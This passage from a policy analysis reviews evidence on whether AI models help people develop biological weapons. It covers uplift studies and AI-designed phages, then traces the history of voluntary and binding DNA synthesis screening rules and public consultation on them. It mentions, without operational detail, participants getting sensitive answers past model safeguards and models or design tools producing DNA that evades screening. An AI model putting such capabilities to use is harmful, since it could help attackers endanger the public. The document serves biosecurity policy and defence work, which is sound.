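Its main advice on risk was an "if-then" strategy, in which the government would track new datasets and abilities and decide in advance which developments should trigger a closer look. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would test whether models could use them to design more dangerous viruses. This suits sceptics of new rules because it avoids restrictions based on guesses about the future. But it works only if an agency monitors these developments and has the authority to act on what it finds.

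### AI-designed viruses

The third finding soon needed qualifying. Researchers used the Evo models to design bacteriophages based on a small, well-studied phage, and 16 of the 285 designs they built worked. Aharony notes that several of the working viruses differed enough from known ones to plausibly count as new species. But an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues found that Evo 2's viable phage designs stayed within a narrow evolutionary range of known sequences.

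A model can therefore write a working genome for a simple virus when it has a natural one to follow. Designing a human pathogen is much harder, because the pathogen would also have to spread between people and overcome their immune systems. Researchers can safely test hundreds of candidate phages on bacteria, but an attacker would have no comparable way to test hundreds of candidate human viruses.

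The committee had listed a model's ability to "predictably generate" a new virus that can replicate as a reason to assess the risk of weapons development. A success rate of about 6% is close enough to justify the assessment, though it is arguably not predictable. Missing data may also be less of an obstacle than the committee thought. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which Evo 2, after being retrained on 110 viruses that infect humans, had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

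### How much models help people

Three studies published in 2026 had control groups, unlike the first of the early studies, and two of the three were much larger than any early study. The three are *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026).

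| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Eight sets of computer tasks, with AI models or with only the internet | Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work related to making a virus, using harmless materials | 5.2% of those with models finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without |
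| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with limited or no training in the relevant field | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, which experts graded without knowing who had used a model | No material help in biology, but material help with radiological plans |

The computer study is the strongest evidence against the old claim that chatbots offer nothing beyond what a search engine does. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may overstate the novices' advantage. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that better users would have gained more. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

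The laboratory study supports the sceptics, but less firmly than its headline figures suggest. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without, so the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

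The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack would be, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But the results may also understate what AI could do, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for advice.

The result surprised many specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that forecasters expected 27% of participants with models to finish, and 12% of those without. METR, one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, notes that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after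 the results. It also warns that such trials struggle to keep up with new models. This one cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four leading models while it was under way.

In the Amazon-led study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's for 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. The model did not meet the study's standard for material help in either field, so impressive answers may add little to what people can already find. However, the standard was strict. It required a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the rating scale, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. Amazon added safeguards after the radiological result, and the model then passed a repeat of the test.

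### Experts and the newest models

People with scientific training may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Anthropic tested this in trials of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's findings, reports that virology plans made with the new model had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model. Nobody produced a complete plan. The model scored 57% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, compared with 22% for experts.

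Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace specialists in creating new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, another page of the summary, lists its weaknesses, including overcomplicated experiments and poor judgement about which approaches would work. In a second trial, on a catastrophic scenario, graders found no plan that was both credible and much improved by the model.

By June, Anthropic was less sure. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but had not crossed its threshold for new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own models, but they are more recent than any of the independent laboratory trials.

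AI agents have weakened another sceptical claim, that only specialists can operate design tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that already carry out some design workflows on their own. In laboratory tests that Chan and colleagues review, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a robot followed to assemble DNA correctly.

### Which sceptical claims still stand

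Sceptics now have to accept that AI can give novices an advantage over the internet, at least for work on a computer. They also have to accept that design tools can be useful to non-specialists and that a model can write a working viral genome.

The physical barrier is still their best argument, because no published study has confirmed an AI-designed human pathogen in the laboratory. But according to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, and more recent than the 2025 laboratory trial, people overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, and current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice may still be unable to follow accurate instructions, but such instructions remove one reason why the people in that trial failed.

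Much less is known about trained scientists working in a laboratory. METR calls for pilot studies of expert teams now, but acknowledges that they will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Sceptics are right that this evidence is missing, but the gap is not reassuring, since trained people have fewer barriers left to overcome.

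Evidence of actual misuse is also ambiguous. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which its models might have supported biological weapons development. Two involved research to enhance dangerous viruses. The company said it did not regard the cases as evidence of imminent threats. The same article cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of a bioweapon or will within two to three years. Such opinions deserve some caution, given how far forecasters overestimated the effect in the laboratory trial.

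### More attention to accidents

Some researchers think the argument about attackers has drawn attention away from accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026, says that laboratory accidents already happen often, and that AI will enable more people to attempt advanced work, which may increase the number of accidents. Some of these people, it says, will be hobbyists or staff of poorly funded laboratories, with good intentions but little safety training.

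The 2025 laboratory trial gives this argument some weight. Novices who used AI models started more tasks and got further through them than those without them, but usually did not finish. Their lack of skill makes them less likely to succeed in making a weapon deliberately, though it also adds to the danger if they handle something hazardous by mistake.

GovAI proposes four measures:

- proof of biosafety standards before anyone can use the riskiest models and tools
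- a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology
- checks on biosafety by insurers, funders and investors
- containment standards for automated laboratories, including when an experiment must stop.

Sceptics could accept most of these measures without agreeing about the risk of terrorism, although the first is a rule on access to models. Better biosafety would also make some misuse easier to notice. GovAI does not see it as a substitute for measures against deliberate attacks, which are rarer than accidents but could be far more severe.

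### AI for defence first

Edward You represented the FBI when US officials wrote the 2010 guidance on DNA screening. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he argues that using AI to solve biosecurity problems deserves at least as much attention as the threats AI creates. Those officials knew more about dangerous sequences than about why people ordered them, so he would now also consult people who understand logistics and relations between suppliers and customers.

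The National Academies' committee wanted agencies to fund AI tools for designing vaccines and treatments, and to build networks that detect outbreaks early. It also proposed a partnership between government and industry that would be ready to start in an emergency. The partnership would be modelled partly on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

Spending on defence is easy to justify under uncertainty because it would help against natural outbreaks even if AI never produced a weapon. But defenders face physical delays too. A model might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Defence can therefore reduce the damage from an attack, but it would probably come too late for the first victims.

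### Why a sceptic may still favour DNA screening

The open letter of June 2026 showed that people who disagree about AI can still agree on DNA screening. Screening appeals to sceptics of new rules on models because it checks designs when they are turned into physical DNA, without restricting the models. It also works well for known viruses, which are easier to make and to recognise than new pathogens. The National Academies' committee described screening as an important checkpoint, though it cannot stop someone who takes a pathogen from nature or a laboratory.

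Aharony cites work in which design tools produced variants of 72 proteins of concern that got past existing screening. According to the summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could design DNA that evaded screening or DNA that assembled correctly, but not reliably DNA that did both. The committee called for research on better screening methods, including ones that use AI. Sceptics have a particular reason to support that research, because their case against new rules on models depends on designs remaining difficult to make.

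## Does guidance that nobody enforces change behaviour?

DNA suppliers offer the longest test of unenforced biosecurity guidance. The US health department published its first advice for them in 2009, and federal law still does not require them to screen orders. Most large suppliers screen anyway. But some started before the government asked, and for years outsiders had few ways to check how well they screened. AI developers have a shorter record, and the largest companies behave very differently from the academics who build most biological design tools.

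### Screening before the guidance

Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace voluntary screening to companies such as Blue Heron Biotech, which was checking orders by the early 2000s. Suppliers had commercial reasons to be careful. A 2004 law made it a serious crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, and defined the virus so broadly that it might have covered the strain in smallpox vaccine. Companies feared that filling an innocent order could make them accomplices. Unflattering press coverage in 2006 added to the pressure. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their practices and lobby for clearer regulation. The consortium agreed a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders, but the group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

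In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended compulsory common standards for screening. It also wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that met them. A group of agencies took up the problem the next year and chose voluntary guidance instead, because officials could update it as the science advanced and would not have to set up a regulator. The White House ordered a funding condition in 2023, almost 17 years after the board proposed one.

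Meanwhile, suppliers were arguing over how strict to be. A group of German firms drafted a code that relied on human experts to interpret the results of automated searches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a faster and cheaper method that used software and a list of known dangerous sequences, with no expert review. Critics objected that it would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and by September its backers had withdrawn it, although no regulator had forbidden it. Suppliers could evidently hold one another to a standard, at least in a small industry whose leading firms cared about their reputations.

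On 19 November 2009, five companies, including GeneArt and DNA2.0, launched the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under its protocol, members would check customers, keep records for eight years, compare every order with databases of regulated pathogens and have an expert review any worrying match.

### The guidance of 2010

The US government published its own draft eight days later. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) asked suppliers to verify their customers and watch for red flags, such as a request to mislabel the package. It also asked them to check sequences of 200 base pairs or more against the government's lists of dangerous agents. HHS called the guidance voluntary and wrote it to fit suppliers' existing protocols "with minimal cost".

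In January 2010 the consortium announced that the draft largely matched its protocol, and that it would test and implement the details that differed. The final version, in October, covered all orders for double-stranded DNA, but suppliers were still expected to catch only dangerous stretches of at least 200 base pairs. Some people in the industry considered this a lower standard than the one they already met, so the guidance cannot have changed much for their firms.

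The guidance may have mattered more to companies that had not yet set up a screening system. The consortium, which required new members to show that they could screen, grew from five members to 23, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a partnership of American scientists and companies. But this growth is weak evidence that the guidance changed companies' behaviour, because firms that already screened had the most to gain from joining. The consortium also did not retest members, so membership showed only that a company had once had a working system.

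The best early evidence on compliance is a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organisation. It found that voluntary compliance was pervasive, as Epstein and colleagues recount, but also argued that a funding condition would give suppliers "a strong incentive" to follow the guidance. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that consortium members were still screening voluntarily, but that others had begun to question whether the practice would remain feasible and effective.

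The voluntary system was also slow to change. The consortium did not update its protocol until 2017, and *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* noted in 2019 that this was still the only update. HHS started to review its own guidance in 2018, let the review lapse and restarted it in August 2020.

### The 2023 revision and the 2024 framework

When HHS replaced the guidance in October 2023, it asked suppliers to screen RNA and single-stranded DNA as well, and to look for dangerous stretches as short as 50 nucleotides. It also asked them to look beyond the government's lists for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity in other organisms. HHS extended its advice to laboratories, resellers and makers of benchtop machines.

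The consortium rewrote its protocol in September 2024, partly to align it with the new guidance. It is harder to establish how much its members' daily work changed. Kane and Parker had interviewed suppliers about their practices for *Screening State of Play* (2024). According to Epstein and colleagues, the 18 companies in the study treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until their checks cleared it. But firms differed in how sensitive their checks were and how they monitored their own performance, which Kane and Parker blamed on a lack of standardised oversight. The interviews probably make screening look better than it is, since companies that do not screen have little reason to volunteer for them. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) says test purchases suggest that screening across the industry is too weak to stop a determined buyer, although the consortium has called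 one test-purchase study misleading.

The 2024 Screening Framework turned much of this advice into a funding condition that relied on suppliers' own attestations. Someone with authority had to sign each attestation, and OSTP (2024) required suppliers to update it by 1 January each year. A supplier that stopped complying had three days to tell its customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security kept a public list of companies that had attested, so buyers could for the first time look up which suppliers said they met a federal standard.

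However, the list recorded only promises. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), based on seven workshops with suppliers and other experts, found that suppliers had "no means to measure the performance of their screening systems", so a company could sign in good faith without knowing whether its screening worked. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were supposed to develop standards and tests, but they had not finished when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. Later that year, 15 years after the first federal guidance, NIST published a comparison of screening tools on a standard set of sequences, according to *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*.

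The funding condition was due to apply from 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292 directed officials to revise or replace the framework. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as rescinding it, but the Center for Health Security noted in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the order did not explicitly do so. Some academic researchers told Epstein and colleagues they thought the 2023 guidance had also lapsed. This confusion left even people who wanted to comply unsure what to follow.

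The framework was too short-lived to be a good test of whether funding conditions work, but the prospect of such conditions influenced at least one company. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

### How many suppliers screen

The answer depends on whether one counts orders or companies. The experts cited by Hovde and colleagues thought that about 20% of synthetic DNA orders went unscreened, yet Zakaria and colleagues could identify screening at only a small fraction of the world's suppliers. Both can be true because a few large firms fill a large share of the orders. Mehta and Hopkins found that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

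IFP gives mostly economic reasons why some firms do not screen. Nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so suppliers consider the risk small. Checking customers costs suppliers money, while the benefit of preventing an attack goes to the public. If an attack did happen, investigators might struggle to trace the DNA to its maker. Such a firm will tend to ignore guidance unless its customers, insurers or competitors give it a reason to comply.

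Partial compliance might still deter attackers if they cannot tell which DNA suppliers screen. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves did not know which cars to avoid. IFP modelled a DNA buyer who may be deterred, caught or able to try again. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference to the risk, but the benefit grew quickly once the share passed 50–60%. IFP chose 80% as its target for 2030.

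These percentages depend on assumptions about attackers' behaviour that are hard to test. IFP also campaigns for a screening law, and the model supports its case that gradual voluntary progress will not be enough. Still, the model illustrates a problem with voluntary compliance. A public list of suppliers that screen helps honest customers reward them, but it also shows attackers which companies have not promised to screen.

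### Biological design tools

Academic developers of AI models have had guidance for less time, and there is little sign that most follow it. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) covers more than 360 biological models and reports that fewer than 3% had any safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on access. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

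Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 models released from about September 2024 onwards, after the protein designers had published their commitments. It found safeguards in 3.2% of them, but more than half of those were chatbots and other leading general-purpose models. Among the rest, 1.4%, or about 17 models, had safeguards. Developers reported testing 2.3% of all the models for dangerous abilities, and most of those were also general-purpose models.

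The two surveys cannot show whether practice has improved, because the earlier one concentrated on prominent and advanced models, while the later one also covered many obscure ones. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from published papers, and its staff then checked every reported safeguard. They could have missed safeguards that developers did not write about, and they did not judge whether the reported ones worked.

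Many of these models may not need restrictions. Nearly half are for designing proteins or small molecules, and far fewer predict the properties of pathogens. But a team that considers its model harmless can say so in a sentence or two, and hardly any papers contain even a brief assessment of misuse. Most teams therefore probably either do not consider misuse or do not think it worth reporting.

The survey does not distinguish the protein designers who signed the 2024 commitments from other developers, so its low overall figure does not show whether signatories behave better than others or whether they broke their promises. A fair test would compare similar models from signatories and non-signatories, before and after the commitments. Even then, signing might not explain a difference between the groups, because people who already cared about safety were probably more likely to sign.

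Some signatories have at least supported stronger rules in public. David Baker, who directs the institute that organised the commitments, signed the June 2026 open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. He and his colleagues had already promised to buy only from suppliers that screen, so the law would in effect hold every supplier to the standard the signatories had chosen.

### The largest AI developers

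Epoch AI found safeguards in 95% of leading general-purpose models. It describes risk assessments and pre-release tests as standard practice among their developers, citing GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro as examples. For much of the period it covered, these companies faced no more legal pressure in the United States than a university laboratory did.

Large developers had other reasons to act. They have staff to run the tests, reputations to protect and enough money to attract lawsuits. Safeguards are also easier to add to a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers than to a model that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that leading developers had publicly committed to researching, using and sharing measures against biological misuse.

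In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with stronger biological safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. This is some of the best evidence that a company's own framework can affect its conduct, since the extra safeguards cost money and inconvenienced some users. Anthropic introduced its safeguards in May, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August. The three companies' more recent conduct is harder to attribute to voluntary promises, because they now face European fines and, since January 2026, California's law.

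The tests are less consistent than readers might assume from the headline figure. Two companies can both report an evaluation even if one tested only factual knowledge and the other ran trials with people. Outside evaluators help, but their work also has limits. SecureBio, a non-profit that assessed new OpenAI models, did not systematically check whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern.

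### Three effects of guidance

Companies may do what guidance recommends for reasons that have little to do with it. Their conduct is evidence that the guidance influenced them only if they would have acted differently without it.

California provides a small but fairly clear example of guidance changing conduct without enforcement. The state's 2022 law required one public university system to adopt a policy on buying synthetic DNA, but only requested that the University of California do so. The university issued purchasing guidance eight months after the law passed, according to Mehta and Hopkins's list of policies. The consortium's 2024 revision of its protocol is another example, although members also knew that a funding condition was coming. Both organisations were already willing to cooperate, and there is much less evidence that guidance persuades reluctant ones.

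The 2010 guidance largely recorded what members of the consortium already did. Writing down existing practice can still help new companies, courts and insurers judge what counts as adequate. But those members' screening should not be counted as a success for the guidance, because they had decided to do it earlier.

The evidence that unenforced guidance changes behaviour is strongest where the guidance becomes the text of a later rule, because the documents show what later drafters kept.

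| Document | What suppliers should screen | How long they should keep records | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol, 2009 | Every order | 8 years | Condition of membership |
| HHS guidance, 2010 | Stretches of 200 base pairs | 8 years | Advice |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Stretches of 50 nucleotides | 3 years, or 8 if possible | Advice |
| 2024 Screening Framework | Stretches of 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 3 years | Funding condition, halted in 2025 |
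| 2026 Screening Policy | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | 8 years | Funding condition |

Some wording in official rules also came from private ones. In 2017, the consortium's members promised to sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories and researchers with a legitimate purpose. HHS adopted the term in its 2023 guidance. In 2024, ISO published an international standard for DNA manufacturers that included screening for dangerous stretches of 50 base pairs or more.

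A voluntary text can therefore matter years later even if it changes little at first. Suppliers find out which parts are practical, and officials who want a binding rule can build on existing text. OSTP published the 2024 framework six months after the White House asked for it, helped by the guidance that HHS had just revised. But weaknesses can survive along with the useful wording. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves from 2009 until the 2026 Screening Policy introduced independent checks.

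### Why governments moved towards binding rules

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. The second figure includes letters, a press release and bills that did not pass, so it overstates the change in the rules, but interest clearly grew. Mehta and Hopkins argue that several developments combined to produce this growth: the pandemic and AI made the problem more prominent, workable policies already existed, and industry and both political parties were supportive. Their explanation is plausible, but it does not show which development mattered most.

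The pandemic probably helped to revive work on the guidance. HHS asked for outside views in August 2020, a few months after COVID-19 reached the United States. But officials had started the review in 2018, the year Canadian researchers published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The revised guidance was still voluntary, so the pandemic explains the update better than it explains the decision to attach penalties.

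There is a stronger case that concern about AI led to that decision, because President Biden ordered the funding condition in his 2023 executive order on AI. But the condition remained after President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May he called for a stricter condition in an order about dangerous gain-of-function research. Concern about AI may have started the policy, but by 2025 the policy evidently had other support.

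AI may matter more to how strict the rules become. Monrad and colleagues (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents could make many current screening methods inadequate unless developers improve them. They work for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds efforts to secure the DNA supply and also paid for Epoch AI's survey.

The third explanation is that responsible suppliers wanted all suppliers to face the same rules. NTI reports that major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organise the 2026 open letter, lists leaders of DNA manufacturers among the signatories. But companies had wanted clearer rules since 2006, so this wish alone cannot explain why the government acted in 2023. Falling prices might explain the timing. DNA became much cheaper to make while experts still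 had to review suspicious orders, so screening took up a growing share of a supplier's costs, and competitors that skipped it gained a bigger advantage each year.

A comparison with AI models gives the industry explanation some support. If fear of AI were the main cause, biological models would probably face binding rules as well as DNA. The US policies of 2026 put most of their requirements on DNA orders and laboratories, where many leading suppliers had asked for rules. But DNA screening also had tested procedures and the support of many AI sceptics, so it would have been easier to regulate even without the suppliers' requests.

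Policies in other countries complicate all three explanations. The pandemic and AI affected every government, yet the EU and New Zealand proposed compulsory screening, Britain issued voluntary guidance, and China and India have no national policy. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the differences partly to informal contacts between officials and partly to the size of each market. These factors would explain how the idea spread, but not why the first government adopted it.

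Official drafts and meeting notes from 2020 to 2023 could help to distinguish between these explanations, since they might show when officials first wanted a binding condition and what reasons they gave. If the pandemic was decisive, the records should show officials discussing tighter laboratory rules at the same time. If AI was decisive, they should show discussion of design tools and chatbots before the funding condition appeared. If industry's wish for equal terms drove the change, suppliers with the thinnest profit margins should have been among the first to ask for compulsory screening.

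Measuring the same suppliers repeatedly would give better evidence on whether guidance works. In Britain, the government's science department (DSIT) and the research institute RAND Europe have surveyed users of synthetic DNA about how institutions implement and monitor screening. Surveys can show whether people know about guidance, but finding out whether suppliers catch dangerous orders requires tests.

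The 2026 Screening Policy makes such a test possible. Before it takes full effect in October 2027, NIST could compare screening by suppliers that have federally funded customers with screening by suppliers that sell only to private buyers, then repeat the comparison a year later. Both groups will be able to read the same standards, but only the first will lose customers by ignoring them. If the second group improves nearly as much as the first, that would show that published standards can change behaviour without a penalty.

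## Does consulting researchers change what the rules say?

Researchers and companies have changed the details of American biosecurity guidance by commenting on it. They have had much less influence on whether rules are binding or on what the government pays for. The best evidence comes from DNA screening, because the US health department, HHS, published the comments it received and explained how it responded. There is less evidence about AI models. NIST asked the public 23 questions about chemical and biological AI models in October 2024, but it is hard to connect any later rule to the answers.

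### How officials ask for advice

People who answer a request for information can influence which problems an agency takes up, but they have no draft to correct. If the agency publishes a draft for comment, commenters' influence is easier to see because anyone can compare the draft with the final version.

Governments also appoint advisory committees of outside experts. A 1972 law requires most such federal committees to have balanced membership and meet in public. The main one for this subject is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Officials did not follow its 2006 advice to make DNA screening standards compulsory, so even a formal recommendation from the government's own advisers may not change the rules.

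Listening sessions are less formal. Officials invite people to speak and usually do not promise a written reply. NIH planned such sessions in 2025, when it began to revise its biosafety rules.

In a closed workshop, people can talk more freely about dangerous details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes one held in Washington in June 2025, while the White House was working on new policies. More than 50 people took part, including staff from two congressional offices. They broadly favoured several layers of defence, such as access controls on AI models and DNA screening. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, paid for the event, and one of its staff wrote the background paper. The organisers did not publish who held which view, so outsiders cannot judge how far the choice of participants affected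 the conclusions.

Scientists sometimes run the consultation themselves. After a 2012 dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu, the Swiss Academy of Sciences invited life scientists to three discussion sessions and a panel debate to help it write a code of conduct. The organisers, who describe the project in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, also expected it to make researchers more aware of misuse, a benefit that does not depend on whether anyone's comments change the text.

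### Why US agencies can often skip public comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to issue an ordinary regulation must publish the proposal, accept written comments and explain its decision. If the agency ignores an important objection, a court can strike the regulation down.

Most American rules on biosecurity and AI avoid the notice-and-comment procedure because they are guidance or funding conditions. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies issue general statements of policy without comment, since these do not legally bind anyone. It also exempts rules about grants and contracts, on the theory that the government can decide how to spend its own money. HHS waived the exemption for grants in 1971 but reclaimed it in March 2025, so NIH, which is part of HHS, can now use it too.

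Agencies often still choose to consult, but they generally have no legal duty to answer comments they request voluntarily. The main limit is that a court may treat "guidance" as a regulation if the agency enforces it like one.

A separate law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires agencies to invite comments before they collect the same information from ten or more people. In July 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on the form that DNA suppliers would use to attest that they followed the 2024 Screening Framework (*Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations*, 2024). The law guaranteed suppliers a chance to comment on the form, but not on the framework itself, which the White House had issued three months earlier.

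### What comments changed in the DNA screening guidance

In August 2020, HHS asked how it should update its 2010 guidance, and it accepted comments for more than 120 days. It published a draft in April 2022, took comments for another 60 days and issued the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, in October 2023. The table compares the first-round requests, as summarised by HHS, with the final text.

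| Subject | What commenters said in 2020 | What HHS decided by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Material to screen | All wanted RNA and single-stranded DNA included | Included both |
| Shortest length to screen | Most wanted less than 200 base pairs, and several suggested 40–50 | Kept 200 for the time being, but recommended 50 within three years |
| Dangerous sequences outside the government's lists | Most wanted them covered, though some worried about the cost | Recommended covering them as soon as practical |
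| Keeping records for eight years | Most had no difficulty storing data, but start-ups might | At least three years, and longer if this was not too burdensome |
| Database of regulated sequences | All thought it would be valuable, and some wanted the government to maintain it | Encouraged others to develop databases |
| Official lists of approved or restricted customers | Some wanted the government to provide them | Asked customers to provide proof of legitimacy with risky orders |

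HHS accepted many requests to change its advice, but it did not agree to build what suppliers wanted. Commenters estimated that following the guidance cost about $15 an order, much of it for expert review. Some asked for a government service that would answer screening queries within two hours. HHS instead asked scientists to tell the supplier when an order contained a sequence of concern, which moved part of the work from suppliers to their customers.

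The second round of comments may have narrowed the guidance's initial scope. The 2022 draft defined sequences of concern to include sequences from unregulated organisms that contribute to disease or toxicity. The final version initially applied the term only to regulated agents and recommended adding the others when practical. This would have addressed the concern about cost, but HHS wrote that it had also taken "other considerations" into account, so the comments may not have been the reason for the change.

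HHS had an interest in presenting itself as responsive, and it would probably have made some of these changes anyway. By 2020, for example, scientists could easily convert RNA into DNA, so guidance that covered only double-stranded DNA was out of date. The shorter record-keeping period is better evidence that comments mattered. Storage was getting cheaper and most commenters did not ask for a change, so HHS seems to have responded to a specific problem that a few people raised about start-ups.

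The 2026 Screening Policy reversed that change by going back to eight years. But it also makes NIST responsible for an official list of sequences of concern, similar to what commenters had wanted in 2020. They got it only when the government decided to make screening a condition of funding and needed a common standard to enforce.

Research on ordinary regulations also suggests that comments can influence rules, though perhaps not everyone's comments do. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared about 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 comments. They found that businesses influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. A smaller study by Marissa Golden in 1998 had found no undue business influence, so the size of the imbalance is uncertain. Both studies covered regulations for which agencies had to consider comments.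 Commenters on voluntary guidance have less leverage, because the agency can ignore them without risking a lawsuit.

### The 2024 request on chem-bio AI models

NIST's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, published its request for information on 4 October 2024 and gave people until 3 December to reply. NIST wanted case studies and practical recommendations as well as opinions. Its questions fell into five groups:

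- how to test models for dangerous abilities, and whether one method could work for many kinds of model
- how to prevent misuse, including what to do about datasets that could make a model more dangerous after its release
- what risks and benefits arise when chem-bio models work with each other, with chatbots or in automated laboratories
- how the models might strengthen or weaken existing defences, such as DNA screening
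- which research is most urgent, and how universities, companies and governments should cooperate.

None of the questions was about whether tests or safeguards should be compulsory. NIST also warned that it would publish the comments unredacted. This made the process open, but it also gave anyone who knew of a specific weakness in a safeguard good reason to leave it out of their comments.

EBRC, the partnership of American synthetic biologists and companies, wanted officials and scientists to agree on capability thresholds, or abilities that would make a model especially open to misuse. If researchers applied for public money to build a model that might reach one, a panel of AI and biosecurity experts could review the plan and recommend safeguards. But EBRC thought restricting access to publicly developed data was probably not feasible, because it would go against scientists' habit of sharing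 and lead some to recreate the datasets. It also described the reaction to AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind first offered only through a controlled service limited to 10 submissions a day. Many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review, and the company later released code for non-commercial use.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued for more control in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). It proposed closer scrutiny of a biological model if its developers claimed it had a dangerous ability, trained it on highly sensitive data, or used more than 10²³ operations to train it. It also said the government should keep new sensitive data out of public databases and advise developers not to publish the weights of models with the most dangerous abilities. The center expected the vast majority of models to be unaffected.

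The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, commented mainly on how chatbots and specialised models might work together. It asked for more research on how an attacker might use the combination and where the attempt would fail. It also asked whether advanced AI could help someone steal a dangerous biological model. The Forum suggested that AI safety institutes help set norms for reporting test results without spreading hazardous details, but it did not ask for binding rules.

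The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called for compulsory evaluations of chem-bio models in its *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), and suggested that the government consider licensing some of them. It also wanted the law to require DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories (which run experiments remotely for paying customers) to screen customers and orders.

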